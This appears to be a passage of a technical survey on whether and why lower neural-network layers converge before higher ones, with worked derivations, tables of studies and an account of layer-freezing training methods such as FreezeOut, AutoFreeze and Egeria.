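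The effect did not appear in the vision transformer or with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the same learning rate for every weight. It also disappeared when Sharon and Dar changed a constant in Adam to switch off the scaling of the steps. The network also had to be wide enough. The first layer drifted back when the first block had 64 filters (the standard width) or 52, but not when it had 42 or 32.

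Sharon and Dar's account conflicts with work by Chowers and Weiss, who found that the first-layer filters of convolutional networks take on a typical form, very different from their random start. Sharon and Dar think the difference is due to the length of training. In one example they cite, Chowers and Weiss stopped after 200 epochs, about when the network began to fit its data perfectly. Training length also limits how far Sharon and Dar's finding applies, because large language models see most of their data only once or a few times and rarely reach the stage at which the drift began.

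Sharon and Dar found that CKA for the first layer was high between any two epochs they compared, so this layer could look settled just because its CKA starts high. They note that Kornblith and colleagues had already found a CKA slightly above 0.8 between the first layers of a trained and an untrained convolutional network.

To check this with a measure tied to the task, Sharon and Dar trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations at each epoch. They then sampled 2,500 points on each of 500 planes through the space of images and counted how often the classifiers from two epochs gave a point the same label. By this measure, the first layer changed much more than it had when measured by CKA. The drift back towards randomness was also temporary, and by the end of training the layer could differ from a random one again.

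One way to account for a layer's starting value is to compute the share of the initial distance it has covered, $(s_\ell(t) - s_\ell(0))/(1 - s_\ell(0))$. Suppose a lower layer starts at 0.80 and has reached 0.90 at some checkpoint, while a higher layer has gone from 0.10 to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.90, the lower layer has settled and the higher one is well short of settling. But the lower layer has covered 50% of its distance and the higher one 56%. The raw values show which layer is closer to its final form, while the share covered shows which is learning faster.

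### The evidence side by side

The last two studies in the table did not compare layers with their own final state, so they do not test the order directly.

| Study | Architecture and data | Measure | Did lower layers settle first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10; LSTM on Penn Treebank | SVCCA | Broadly yes; in the image networks, the very top layers are an exception |
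| Morcos and colleagues | LSTMs on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 | PWCCA; cosine and Euclidean distance as controls | Yes, but the result for the deeper network changes noticeably under unweighted CCA |
| Saini and colleagues | ResNet, Wide ResNet and DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | CKA on graphs of related inputs; linear CKA | Yes, with jumps at each cut in the learning rate |
| Diehl Martinez and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Linear CKA on what each layer adds | Yes, at every size |
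| *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* | Pythia, 70 to 410 million parameters | Similarity of dictionaries | Yes, but only the lowest two layers settled before the end |
| Sharon and Dar | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet | CKA between pairs of epochs; agreement of linear classifiers | Not consistently; under Adam, the first layer moves late in training |
| Sharon and Dar | ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN | The same | No; the layers change together |
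| Liu and colleagues | Pythia design, fine-tuned on code | Linear CKA before and after fine-tuning | Not tested; the final layer changes less after midtraining |
| Kapil and Upla | ViT-Small/16 on ImageNet-100 | CKA and SVCCA between layers; covariance between patches | Not tested; the last block changes most |

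## Why lower layers tend to settle first

There are several explanations for why lower layers tend to settle first, and some contradict each other. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, point out that lower layers might stop early because they have reached their best state, or because gradients no longer reach them. Freezing them does no harm in the first case, but in the second it locks in layers that could still have improved. The order may also result largely from measuring representations instead of weights.

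### Drift that higher layers inherit

A layer's output changes when its own weights change, but also when its input changes. Let $h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}; \theta_\ell)$ be the output of layer $\ell$ with weights $\theta_\ell$, and let a star mark the values at the end of training. The distance from the final output then splits into two terms:

$$h_\ell - h_\ell^* = \underbrace{f_\ell(h_{\ell-1};\theta_\ell) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1};\theta_\ell^*)}_{\text{own change}} + \underbrace{f_\ell(h_{\ell-1};\theta_\ell^*) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}^*;\theta_\ell^*)}_{\text{inherited change}}.$$

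Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the size of the whole difference and $\epsilon_\ell$ the size of the layer's own change. Let $K_\ell$, the gain, be the largest factor by which the finished layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Then

$$\Delta_\ell \le \epsilon_\ell + K_\ell\,\Delta_{\ell-1}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \Delta_L \le \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \epsilon_\ell \prod_{k>\ell} K_k .$$

Researchers test every checkpoint on the same inputs, so the lowest layer's output changes between checkpoints only if its own weights change. The output of each higher layer also depends on changes in the layers below it.

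If five layers each have a gain of 1 and add 10% drift of their own, drifts that all point the same way add up to 50% at the top. Independent drifts partly cancel, and their squares add, which gives $\sqrt{5 \times 0.1^2} \approx 22\%$. From the bottom up, the layers' outputs are then 10%, 14%, 17%, 20% and 22% away from their final values, although the weights of all five layers are equally close to final.

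Now suppose that every layer's own drift halves every 1,000 steps, and that a layer counts as settled once its total drift is below 5%. The bottom layer settles after 1,000 steps and the top layer after about 2,160, even though the weights in every layer converge at the same rate. Every layer has covered half of its initial distance after 1,000 steps. If inheritance were the whole explanation, the order should therefore disappear when researchers measure the share of its initial distance that each layer has covered.

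The size of the effect depends heavily on the gain. With a gain of 1.5, the same five drifts produce 67% at the top, and with a gain of 0.5 they produce less than 12%. The drifts also may not be independent, because training updates all the layers against the same loss, so a higher layer can learn to compensate for a change below it.

*LCA Loss Change Allocation for Neural Network Training* provides evidence for inheritance without using representations. It divides each change in the training loss among the weights that produced it. By this measure, learning was synchronised across layers and often peaked on the same iterations. This is expected if the layers' weights learn together and the representations only appear to settle in order. However, layers whose learning peaks at the same time may still finish at different times. Resetting a single layer of a finished network to earlier weights,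 as in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, is a more direct way to separate the two terms.

Shifting inputs keep the higher layers' outputs changing, and might also slow those layers' learning. Many researchers once thought batch normalisation succeeded because it limited such shifts. However, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) found in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* that stable input distributions had little to do with its success. Batch normalisation instead smooths the loss surface, which makes the gradients more predictable. A higher layer therefore seems able to learn reasonably well while its inputs are still changing, even though its representation cannot settle.

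Information theory offers another reason to expect a bottom-up order. A higher layer computes its output from the layer below, so it cannot contain information about the correct answer that the lower layer has lost. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses this principle to explain why lower layers move first early in training. Later, when the layers discard irrelevant information, the top layers compress first and cause the lower layers to follow. The order should therefore reverse partway through a run, but none of the similarity curves for whole runs clearly show this. The principle is also a weak constraint at the start of training, because a lower layer with random weights may already preserve most of the information in its input.

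### Flatter loss surfaces

Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, call the bottom-up pattern "layer convergence bias" and attribute it to the shape of the loss surface. They argue that lower layers have flatter minima and therefore more stable gradients. The gradient at one step is then a better guide to the next, so these layers train faster.

This may seem surprising, because a flat surface also has small gradients. A single weight near its best value $w^*$ shows when flatness helps. If the loss is $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w-w^*)^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature, each update gives

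$$w_{t+1}-w^* = (1-\eta\lambda)(w_t-w^*).$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step leaves a weight 90% as far from the minimum as it was before. With a curvature of 10, one step reaches the minimum. At 19, the weight overshoots and ends up 90% as far away on the other side, and above 20 it moves further away with every step. A flatter layer therefore learns faster only when the steeper layer would overshoot, and with small steps it learns more slowly.

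Chen and colleagues' explanation thus works best at high learning rates, and the bottom-up order should weaken or even reverse at low ones. The curves from Saini and colleagues are consistent with this, since similarity rose most in the higher layers each time the learning rate fell. But noise from the random choice of training examples would have a similar effect.

Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates*, used Chen and colleagues' method of visualising the loss surface and found a case in which flatness hindered training. They trained a two-layer network on artificial regression data. At several points in training, they moved the lower layer's weights along two random directions and computed the loss over a grid. Over roughly the first 100 iterations, the surface around the lower layer's current weights was notably flat, with a small gradient that gave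 no clear direction. When they let the top layer adjust fully to each setting of the lower layer, the surface became much more sharply curved, with a clear downhill direction.

The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues describe the minima that layers reach, while Zeng and colleagues describe the start of training. However, the second finding shows that a layer's flatness depends on what the layers above it are doing as well as on its position in the network.

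### Low and high frequencies

Chen and colleagues also report that lower layers tend to learn the low-frequency part of the target function and higher layers the high-frequency part. Frequency means how rapidly a function's output varies as its input changes, so $\cos(5x)$ has a higher frequency than $\cos(x)$. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) showed that networks learn low frequencies first, and *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) confirmed this in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lower layers may therefore settle first because they are responsible for the part of the target that networks learn first.

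Xu and Zhou (2021), in *Deep Frequency Principle Towards Understanding Why Deeper Learning Is Faster*, studied what remains for the higher layers to learn. They cut a network at a hidden layer and paired the activations at the cut with the correct labels. This gives the function that the layers above the cut must learn, which they call the effective target function. To estimate its frequency, they replaced each label $y_i$ with a weighted average $y_i^{\text{low}}$ over inputs with similar activations, and computed how much of the labels' energy survived:

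$$\text{low-frequency ratio} = \frac{\sum_i |y_i^{\text{low}}|^2}{\sum_i |y_i|^2}.$$

This averaging removes little of a slowly varying function but much of a rapidly varying one. Xu and Zhou changed the width of the average to see which frequencies dominated.

They applied this to a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 500 neurons, trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At the start, the effective target had a higher frequency for higher layers. During training it moved towards low frequencies faster in the higher layers, and by the end, the higher the layer, the lower the target's dominant frequency. Four versions of ResNet-18 with different numbers of convolutional layers gave a similar result on CIFAR-10. In the deeper versions, the effective target for the last two layers shifted towards low frequencies faster, and the network reached a given accuracy in fewer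 epochs.

This can be reconciled with Chen and colleagues, who assign the high frequencies to the higher layers, because the frequency of a function depends on what counts as its input. Suppose the target is $\cos(5x)$ and a lower layer has learned to compute $u = \cos(5x)$. The target varies rapidly with $x$, but it is a straight line in $u$. A higher layer can therefore contribute rapid variation with respect to the original image while learning a simple function of its own input. On Xu and Zhou's account, the higher layers settle later because their task only becomes easy once the lower layers have learned theirs.

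Dandi and Jacot (2021), in *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis*, reach a conclusion that is harder to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' account. They analyse very wide networks using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training update on one input changes the output on another. The kernel is a sum over layers,

$$\kappa(x,x') = \sum_\ell \big\langle \nabla_{\theta_\ell} f(x),\, \nabla_{\theta_\ell} f(x') \big\rangle,$$

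so they can calculate how much each layer contributes to learning at each frequency. They prove that lower layers are more biased towards high frequencies than higher layers are. The reason is that the gradient for a lower layer contains the derivative of the activation function, and differentiation amplifies rapid variation. For example, the derivative of $\sin(kx)$ is $k\cos(kx)$.

Dandi and Jacot state that in a two-layer network, the lower layer's contribution relative to the higher layer's grows as $i^2$, where $i$ is the degree of the component and components of higher degree vary faster. A simple case suggests that the factor should be $i$. With the activation function $z^2-1$, which has only a component of degree 2, the lower layer contributes $4\rho^2$ and the higher layer $2\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the inner product of two inputs of length one. The ratio is 2, whereas $i^2$ would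 give 4. The lower layer's relative contribution therefore still grows with degree, but more slowly than stated.

If networks learn high frequencies last and lower layers contribute disproportionately to them, lower layers should still be changing late in training, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues' frequency account implies. Dandi and Jacot's result applies to networks so wide that the weights hardly move from their starting values, and to inputs spread evenly over a sphere, so it doesn't refute what Chen and colleagues observed in ordinary networks. But it means that the general preference for low frequencies is not enough to explain the order in which layers settle.

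### Gradients that fade on the way down

The backward pass multiplies the error signal by one matrix for each layer it passes through:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_\ell} = J_{\ell+1}^{\mathsf T}\, J_{\ell+2}^{\mathsf T} \cdots J_L^{\mathsf T}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L},$$

where $J_k$ records how each output of layer $k$ responds to each of its inputs. If every layer halves the signal, a layer ten levels further down receives less than a thousandth of it. *On architectural choices in deep learning* (2017) states as a general property of backpropagation that it moves lower layers more slowly than higher ones. Zeng and colleagues call this the classic belief about training and note that Chen and colleagues' findings challenge it.

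A layer that learns slowly can look as though it settled early. If it hardly moves during the whole run, it is always close to its final state, so its similarity curve is high from step zero. Adilova and colleagues cite work in which lower layers stay closer to their initial weights than higher layers. In such a network, a high similarity score in the lower layers could mean that they learned quickly, that they learned slowly, or that their random initial features were already good enough.

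The error signal also fades because $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial h_L$ usually shrinks as the loss approaches zero, which shrinks the gradients of all layers. This explains why training slows down overall, but it produces a bottom-up order only if the signal is also weaker in lower layers.

Comparing optimisers partly tests whether lower layers settle first because their gradients are smaller. Adam scales its steps in a way that largely cancels differences in gradient size between layers, and the first layer of Sharon and Dar's ResNet moved late in training only when this scaling was on. The layer may therefore have stopped under SGD because its gradients were too small. However, Adam moved it towards a random-looking representation, so the small gradients may have contained little useful signal. Fading gradients also cannot fully explain the order in which layers settle in language models,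 because developers usually train these with Adam or a variant of it.

How a layer converges may depend on the number of directions in the error signal as well as its size. In the Pythia models, Diehl Martinez and colleagues found a correlation between how a layer converges and the rank of its gradients.

Gradients can also grow on the way down. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* (2023) examines networks with normalisation layers, in which multiplying a layer's weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is then perpendicular to the weights, so every update makes them longer:

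$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient. A layer with large gradients soon has long weights, and a step of a given size then turns them by a smaller angle. The paper proves that, at any constant learning rate, the layers' effective learning rates become equal over time, even if the gradients explode at first. Very high learning rates can temporarily widen the gap. In these networks, a difference in gradient size between layers is therefore a temporary condition and not a lasting reason for the lower layers to stop.

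### A linear network with no preferred order

The smallest network with two layers has one weight in each, so that $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. It is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the correct output is $x$ itself, which means that the product $w_1w_2$ must reach 1. With the loss $\frac12(1-w_1w_2)^2$ and very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = (1-w_1w_2)\,w_2, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = (1-w_1w_2)\,w_1 .$$

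Multiplying the first equation by $2w_1$ and the second by $2w_2$ gives the same right-hand side, so $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ grow at the same rate. Hence

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(w_1^2 - w_2^2\right) = 0 .$$

The difference between the squares keeps its initial value throughout training. Together with the condition $w_1w_2=1$, this determines the final weights. For example, if the weights start at $(0.1, 1.0)$, $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays at $-0.99$, so the final $w_1$ satisfies $w_1^2 - 1/w_1^2 = -0.99$, which gives $w_1 \approx 0.79$ and $w_2 \approx 1.27$. If the two layers have different learning rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, the conserved quantity becomes $w_1^2/\eta_1 - w_2^2/\eta_2$.

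| Start $(w_1, w_2)$ | Learning rates | End $(w_1, w_2)$ | Movement of lower weight | Movement of higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | Equal | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| (0.1, 1.0) | Equal | (0.79, 1.27) | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| (1.0, 0.1) | Equal | (1.27, 0.79) | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | Higher layer ten times faster | (0.57, 1.77) | 0.47 | 1.67 |

The two weights reach 1 together if they start at the same value. Otherwise, the weight that starts smaller changes more, whichever layer it is in, so depth itself has no effect.

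Even in this tiny network, which layer settles first depends on the measure. In the run from $(0.1, 1.0)$, the higher layer settles first if we measure closeness to the final value, because its weight comes within 10% of that value while the lower weight is still 29% short. But the lower layer settles first if we measure the share of distance covered, because its weight covers half of its distance by the time the higher one has covered only a third.

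The example also shows that the loss can be flat along one layer's weight because the other layer's weight is small. The curvature of the loss is $w_2^2$ along $w_1$ and $w_1^2$ along $w_2$. At $(0.1, 1.0)$ the curvature is a hundred times greater along the lower weight, and the lower weight moves more. This is the small-step case, in which greater curvature makes a layer train faster.

*Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (Pang, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) cites results showing that the difference in norm between adjacent layers stays constant or vanishes in a broad class of deep networks, so the conservation law also holds beyond the two-weight case. The two-weight network shows that gradient descent does not impose a bottom-up order by itself. But that network has a single input and no nonlinearity, so its higher layer cannot build complex features from simpler ones. A bottom-up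 order could still arise from the way real tasks break down into simple and complex features.

### Changing the speed of individual layers

Raising the learning rate of lower layers late in training should help if they stopped changing for lack of gradient, but should make little difference or do harm if they stopped because they had finished learning. Experiments with separate learning rates for each layer are relevant here, though their main aim is usually faster training or better accuracy.

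He, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *One LR Doesn't Fit All*, trained language models of 60 million to 3 billion parameters with rates that depend on each layer's weights. They computed the eigenvalues of $W^{\mathsf T}W$ for each weight matrix $W$ and fitted a power law, $p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$, to the largest half. According to the theory they rely on, a smaller $\alpha$ means that the layer is better trained. Their method gives layer $i$ the rate

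$$\eta_i = \eta\left(1 + (s-1)\,\frac{\alpha_i - \alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min}}\right),$$

with $s=5$, so the layer that seems furthest behind learns five times faster than the one that seems most advanced. They updated these rates only during the first 20% of training, because $\alpha$ changed little after that.

| Parameters | Perplexity, one rate for all layers | Perplexity, separate rates | Reduction |
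|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 21.94 | 20.30 | 7.5% |
| 135 million | 17.86 | 17.03 | 4.6% |
| 350 million | 12.96 | 12.71 | 1.9% |
| 1 billion | 9.77 | 9.59 | 1.8% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A higher rate alone does not explain the improvement, because perplexity rose to 30.56 when He and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model with the fivefold rate in every layer. Unequal rates alone are not enough either, since three older methods of assigning them mostly did worse than a single well-chosen rate.

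The result most relevant to bottom-up convergence is that the lowest layer, the embedding, was among the least finished in the network as measured by $\alpha$. The embedding turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and its $\alpha$ stayed high throughout training, as did the output layer's. He et al. therefore fixed the embedding at the maximum rate, and the model did worse when they didn't. The remaining differences depended on the type of component, with attention ahead of the MLPs.

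That counts against the idea that lower layers stop because they are good enough. But $\alpha$ measures training quality only indirectly, and the embedding is unusual because the numbers for a rare word receive a useful update only when that word appears. The result is weaker evidence about the layers just above the embedding.

Zeng and colleagues tested the opposite allocation, giving the final layer a learning rate 3 to 10 times higher than that of all the layers below it. They used small networks on two regression tasks, three image datasets and four Atari video games. The unequal rates did as well as or better than using either rate for every layer. In their mathematical account, the lower layers change slowly while the final layer quickly adjusts to the features they currently supply. They do not claim that unequal rates are better in general, and say that equal rates may be preferable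 for many problems.

Pang and colleagues derived the exact test loss of linear networks after one and two training steps, with a fixed total learning rate divided between two layers. An equal division is not optimal after one step, but it becomes locally optimal after two if the network is wide enough and the total rate falls within a certain range. They found a similar shift in simulations of linear networks with four and eight layers and of a small nonlinear network.

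Pang and colleagues attribute the first-step result to the layers' different roles, with the lower layer forming the representation and the higher one reading it out. But in their formula, swapping the two learning rates leaves the loss unchanged, so an unequal split helps equally whichever layer learns faster. The benefit is also very small. At a width $h$ of 1,000, with each rate at $h^{3/2}$, equal rates raise the loss by about 0.001 on a loss of about 0.88.

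Learning rates are an imperfect way to control a layer's speed, because the same step turns long weight vectors less than short ones. Layer rotation, the angle between a layer's current and initial weights, is an alternative measure. Researchers can set each layer's rotation speed directly, and their choice affects how well the trained network performs on new data. The relative speed of the layers can therefore influence which solution a network finds and how soon it finds it.

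Successful training doesn't seem to require any particular ratio of speeds between layers. *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) proves that, for a class of two-layer networks, gradient descent converges at any ratio of the layers' learning rates if each rate is small enough. Zeng and colleagues got good results with a fast top layer, and He and colleagues with a fast embedding. None of these experiments tracked how close each layer was to its final state during training, so they don't show whether changing the speeds also changed the order in which the representations settled.

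Each layer's representation is computed from the one below, which limits how far the order in which layers settle could change. In Zeng and colleagues' setup, the best final layer depends on the features from below, so it keeps shifting until those features stop changing. Making the final layer learn ten times faster lets it follow them more closely, but it still cannot finish before they do. A higher representation will therefore rarely settle before the ones beneath it, unless the higher layers cancel out the changes from below. It doesn't follow that the lower layers' weights stop changing before those above. When the weights stop changing depends on their initial scale, the learning rates and the optimiser, all of which engineers can change.

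## Training methods that freeze layers early

Nearly all methods that freeze layers start with the lowest one and work upwards, usually on the grounds that lower layers converge first. Freezing in this order also saves the most computation, so it would be the natural choice even if all layers converged at the same time.

### What freezing saves

Training a layer takes three computations. The forward pass turns the layer's input into its output. The backward pass computes the gradient for the layer's own weights and the error signal that the layer below needs. *SmartFRZ* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a frozen layer no longer needs its weight gradient, but training can skip the error signal only if every layer below is frozen too.

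Suppose a network has ten equal layers, and each of the three computations takes one unit of compute per layer over a whole run. Each layer then uses 1 unit in the forward pass and 2 in the backward pass, so full training uses 30. Freezing the bottom five layers from the start saves both backward units in each, or 10 in total. Freezing the top five saves only 5, because the error signal still has to pass through them to reach the layers below.

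Most methods freeze layers gradually. If layer $i$ of 10 stops training after a fraction $i/10$ of the run, the backward pass takes $2 \times (0.1 + 0.2 + \dots + 1.0) = 11$ units of compute instead of 20. The forward pass still takes 10, since the higher layers need the frozen layers' outputs, so the total is 21 instead of 30. Using the same stopping times in reverse order, starting from the top layer, involves as much weight updating but saves only half as much compute, for a total of 25.5.

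In general, if layer $i$ has forward cost $c_i$ and trains for a fraction $t_i$ of the run, the cost is

$$C = \sum_i c_i \left(1 + t_i + \max_{j \le i} t_j\right).$$

The last term is for the error signal, which has to go through layer $i$ until that layer and all those below it have stopped. (Strictly, the lowest layer still in training has nobody to pass a signal to. Allowing for this takes one unit off the totals for full and gradual training alike and leaves the savings unchanged.)

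When a layer and all the layers below it are frozen, the same input always produces the same output, so the program can store these outputs and skip the forward pass through those layers as well. In the ten-layer example, this lowers the forward computation from 10 to 5.5 and the total to 16.5, 45% less than full training. This saving requires that the same inputs recur and that storing the outputs adds no computation. Many image classifiers train on randomly cropped or flipped pictures, so their inputs differ at every pass unless the program repeats the same crops. Stored outputs are also of little use in pretraining language models, where the same text is rarely repeated.

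Without stored outputs, freezing can at most triple the speed of training in this example, because the forward pass still takes a third of the original time. That share is realistic, as *EGERIA* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that the forward pass took up to 35% of the time of a training step.

Freezing also saves memory, since the program no longer needs to store a frozen layer's activations for the backward pass. Li and colleagues report memory savings of more than 80% for one image network and about 50% for two others as training proceeds. Machines that train copies of the same network in parallel also have fewer gradients to exchange.

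A shorter run saves computation too. Training the whole network for only 70% of the planned steps takes 21 units, the same as gradual freezing, and training it for 55% takes 16.5. Freezing is therefore worthwhile only if it produces a better network than a shorter run that uses the same amount of computation. Few experiments on freezing make this comparison.

### Fixed schedules

The ten-layer calculation follows the schedule of Freeze Training, a method Raghu and colleagues proposed based on their SVCCA curves. In their convolutional network, layer k of n stops training k/n of the way through the run. In their residual network, whole blocks stop in the same way. They trained both networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over ten runs. Freezing reduced computation and improved accuracy on new images. They compare the effect to early stopping, which ends training before a network starts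 to fit the peculiarities of its training data, but with a different stopping point for each layer.

The improvement in accuracy is evidence that the frozen layers had not finished changing. Freezing a layer that has stopped changing makes no difference to the network, so if freezing raises accuracy, the layer's further changes would have done harm. The schedule also does not depend on how far each layer has converged. In a ten-layer network, the lowest layer trains for a tenth of the run whatever its similarity score.

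Brock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *FreezeOut*, reduce each layer's learning rate smoothly to zero. With time measured as a fraction of the run, layer $i$ has the rate

$$\alpha_i(t) = \tfrac12\,\alpha_i(0)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{t_i}\right)$$

until its stopping time $t_i$, after which the program leaves it out of the backward pass. The user chooses the stopping time of the first layer, and the others follow at even intervals up to the end of the run. In another version, the program cubes all these times, which gives the higher layers a larger share of the training. A first layer set to stop at 0.8 then stops at $0.8^3 = 0.512$, just over halfway.

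Brock and colleagues also tried starting each layer at the rate $\alpha/t_i$, where $\alpha$ is the starting rate of the final layer. A layer that stops halfway through training then starts at double the rate. The learning rate summed over training is $\alpha/2$ for every layer, so by that measure the lower layers get as much training as the higher ones, but in less time. If this works, it shows that lower layers can finish early when they learn faster, but not that they finish early in ordinary training.

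The results varied with the architecture:

- DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, trained up to 20% faster on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test error rose by at most 3% in relative terms. For a network that gets 25% of images wrong, that would be 0.75 percentage points.
- Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100 trained 20% faster and reached higher accuracy than with ordinary training over the same number of epochs.
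- VGG-16, an older convolutional network without residual connections, gained nothing. Brock and colleagues suggest that connections that skip layers may be what makes freezing work in the other two.

For the Wide ResNets, Brock and colleagues did compare FreezeOut with shorter runs. Training for 100 epochs with FreezeOut takes about as long as training for 80 epochs without it, so if FreezeOut gives higher accuracy after the same number of epochs, it does so in less time. They repeated each setting only three or four times, but this is still better evidence than a comparison with a full-length run alone.

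Their formula for predicting the time saved assumes that the backward pass takes as long as the forward pass. It was accurate for the cubed schedule but underestimated the savings of the evenly spaced one, so they multiplied the latter's prediction by 1.3. Assuming that the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass would raise every prediction by a third, which is almost exactly that correction. But the formula would then overestimate the savings of the cubed schedule, so the ratio of the two passes cannot fully explain the underestimate.

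#### FreezeOut in vision transformers

Topcuoglu and Akagündüz (2023), in *Local Masking Meets Progressive Freezing*, applied the cubed schedule with scaled rates to ViT-B, a vision transformer, trained without labels. They built on LocalMIM, which hides 75% of each image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct features of the hidden parts. Lower layers reconstruct fine detail and higher layers coarse structure, each through a small decoder. The lower layers therefore have their own loss nearby, which should help them learn quickly.

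They divided the network into 13 parts, the patch embedding and 12 transformer blocks, and froze them one after another. After freezing a part that fed a decoder, they removed that decoder too. This cut the training time on one GPU by 12.5%, from 48 to 42 hours, over 100 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The same schedule would save about 17% in the ten-layer example. After fine-tuning with labels, the model pretrained with freezing classified 82.5% of test images correctly, compared with 83.2% without freezing.

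In a later thesis, *Efficient Pretraining of Vision Transformers*, Topçuoğlu (2024) reduced the loss of accuracy to 0.1 points by redesigning the learning-rate schedule. FreezeOut did better with longer training and simpler datasets, as one would expect if the lower layers need a certain number of steps to learn, since a layer frozen halfway through a long run has had more steps than one frozen halfway through a short run.

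Another result in the thesis weakens the case for freezing here. A LocalMIM model pretrained for 90 epochs classified images better after fine-tuning than one pretrained for 100, although it was worse at reconstructing the hidden patches. Leaving out the last ten epochs would therefore have saved 10% of the pretraining time without reducing accuracy. The last part of the run, when most of the lower layers are frozen, seems to contribute little to classification anyway.

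### AutoFreeze and the gradient norm

A fixed schedule has to suit the network and the task. In *AutoFreeze*, Liu, Agarwal and Venkataraman (2021) fine-tuned BERT, which has 12 transformer blocks, on several text-classification tasks. Freezing the lowest nine blocks from the start halved training time. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 76.5% on judging whether two sentences mean the same, but only from 92.5% to 91.5% on judging the sentiment of film reviews.

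The obvious remedy is to freeze each layer when its representation stops moving towards its final state. But the final state is unknown during training. AutoFreeze therefore uses gradients, in four steps:

1. Divide each epoch into five intervals, and add up each block's gradients over an interval to get a vector $\Delta_T$.
2. Compute the relative change in the length of this vector since the previous interval,
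$$\eta = \frac{\big|\,\|\Delta_{T-1}\| - \|\Delta_T\|\,\big|}{\|\Delta_{T-1}\|}.$$
3. Rank the blocks still in training by $\eta$, and take the median as the cut-off.
4. Starting from the lowest of these blocks, freeze every block below the cut-off, and stop at the first one that is not.

The user can set a different percentile. Liu and colleagues chose the median because, on two datasets, it closely matched an ideal rule that uses the final network and freezes a layer once its SVCCA score passes 0.9. The 25th percentile froze too few layers, and the 75th froze so many that accuracy fell.

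$\eta$ measures the relative change in the length of a block's summed gradient, not how fast the block is moving. If the length is 10 in two successive intervals, $\eta$ is zero, even though the block may be moving steadily in one direction. A block that has almost stopped can still have an $\eta$ of 0.5, if the length falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Because the cut-off is a percentile, some blocks also always fall below it, however much they are all changing.

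Even a random ranking of the blocks would therefore freeze most of the network over the twenty tests of a four-epoch run. With 12 blocks, the lowest block would fall below the median with probability $1/2$, the lowest two would both do so with probability $5/22$, and so on, so each test would freeze $6/7$ of a block on average. The fact that AutoFreeze freezes many layers from the bottom up is thus not evidence that it does better than chance, though its agreement with the SVCCA rule is some evidence that it does.

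When fine-tuning BERT on larger text tasks, freezing layers made training 1.55 to 2.05 times as fast, and also storing the frozen layers' outputs raised the maximum speedup to 2.55 times. On 650,000 restaurant and business reviews, training time fell from 52.5 hours to 27 with freezing alone and to 24.6 with both methods. Average scores fell by at most about 0.1 points on the six larger tasks for which Liu and colleagues give results.

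In AutoFreeze, reading stored outputs from disk is faster than recomputing them once at least three BERT blocks are frozen. The output for each example takes up 1.57 megabytes, so reading a batch of six takes about 25 milliseconds, while running the same batch through one block takes 11. With 64 GPUs, AutoFreeze reduced training time by a factor of 4.38 on one dataset, but most of the speedup came from using the freed memory for larger batches, which need fewer exchanges of gradients between machines.

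### Egeria and the learning rate

Wang and colleagues designed their system, Egeria, mainly for training from scratch. They first used PWCCA to compare a 56-layer residual network during training on CIFAR-10 with its finished version. Its layers had stable periods, but they all changed again at epochs 100 and 150, when the learning rate fell. Saini and colleagues found similar jumps in other image networks. A method that freezes a layer when it plateaus therefore has to be able to unfreeze it.

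Egeria trains all layers until the initial rapid fall in the loss slows. It then creates a reference model by copying the current network and storing the copy's weights as 8-bit integers, so the copy runs quickly on CPUs while the GPUs continue training. Egeria gives both networks the same batch of inputs and compares their activations in the lowest layer group still in training. The comparison, like CKA, uses a table of how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs.

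Wang and colleagues call the difference between the two tables the layer's plasticity. Egeria smooths the plasticity values, fits a straight line to the recent ones, and freezes the layer group if the slope stays close to zero for a set number of checks, usually ten. It then moves up to the next group. It periodically replaces the reference model with a newer copy. When the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its value at the time of the first freeze, Egeria unfreezes everything and starts again, requiring half as many checks.

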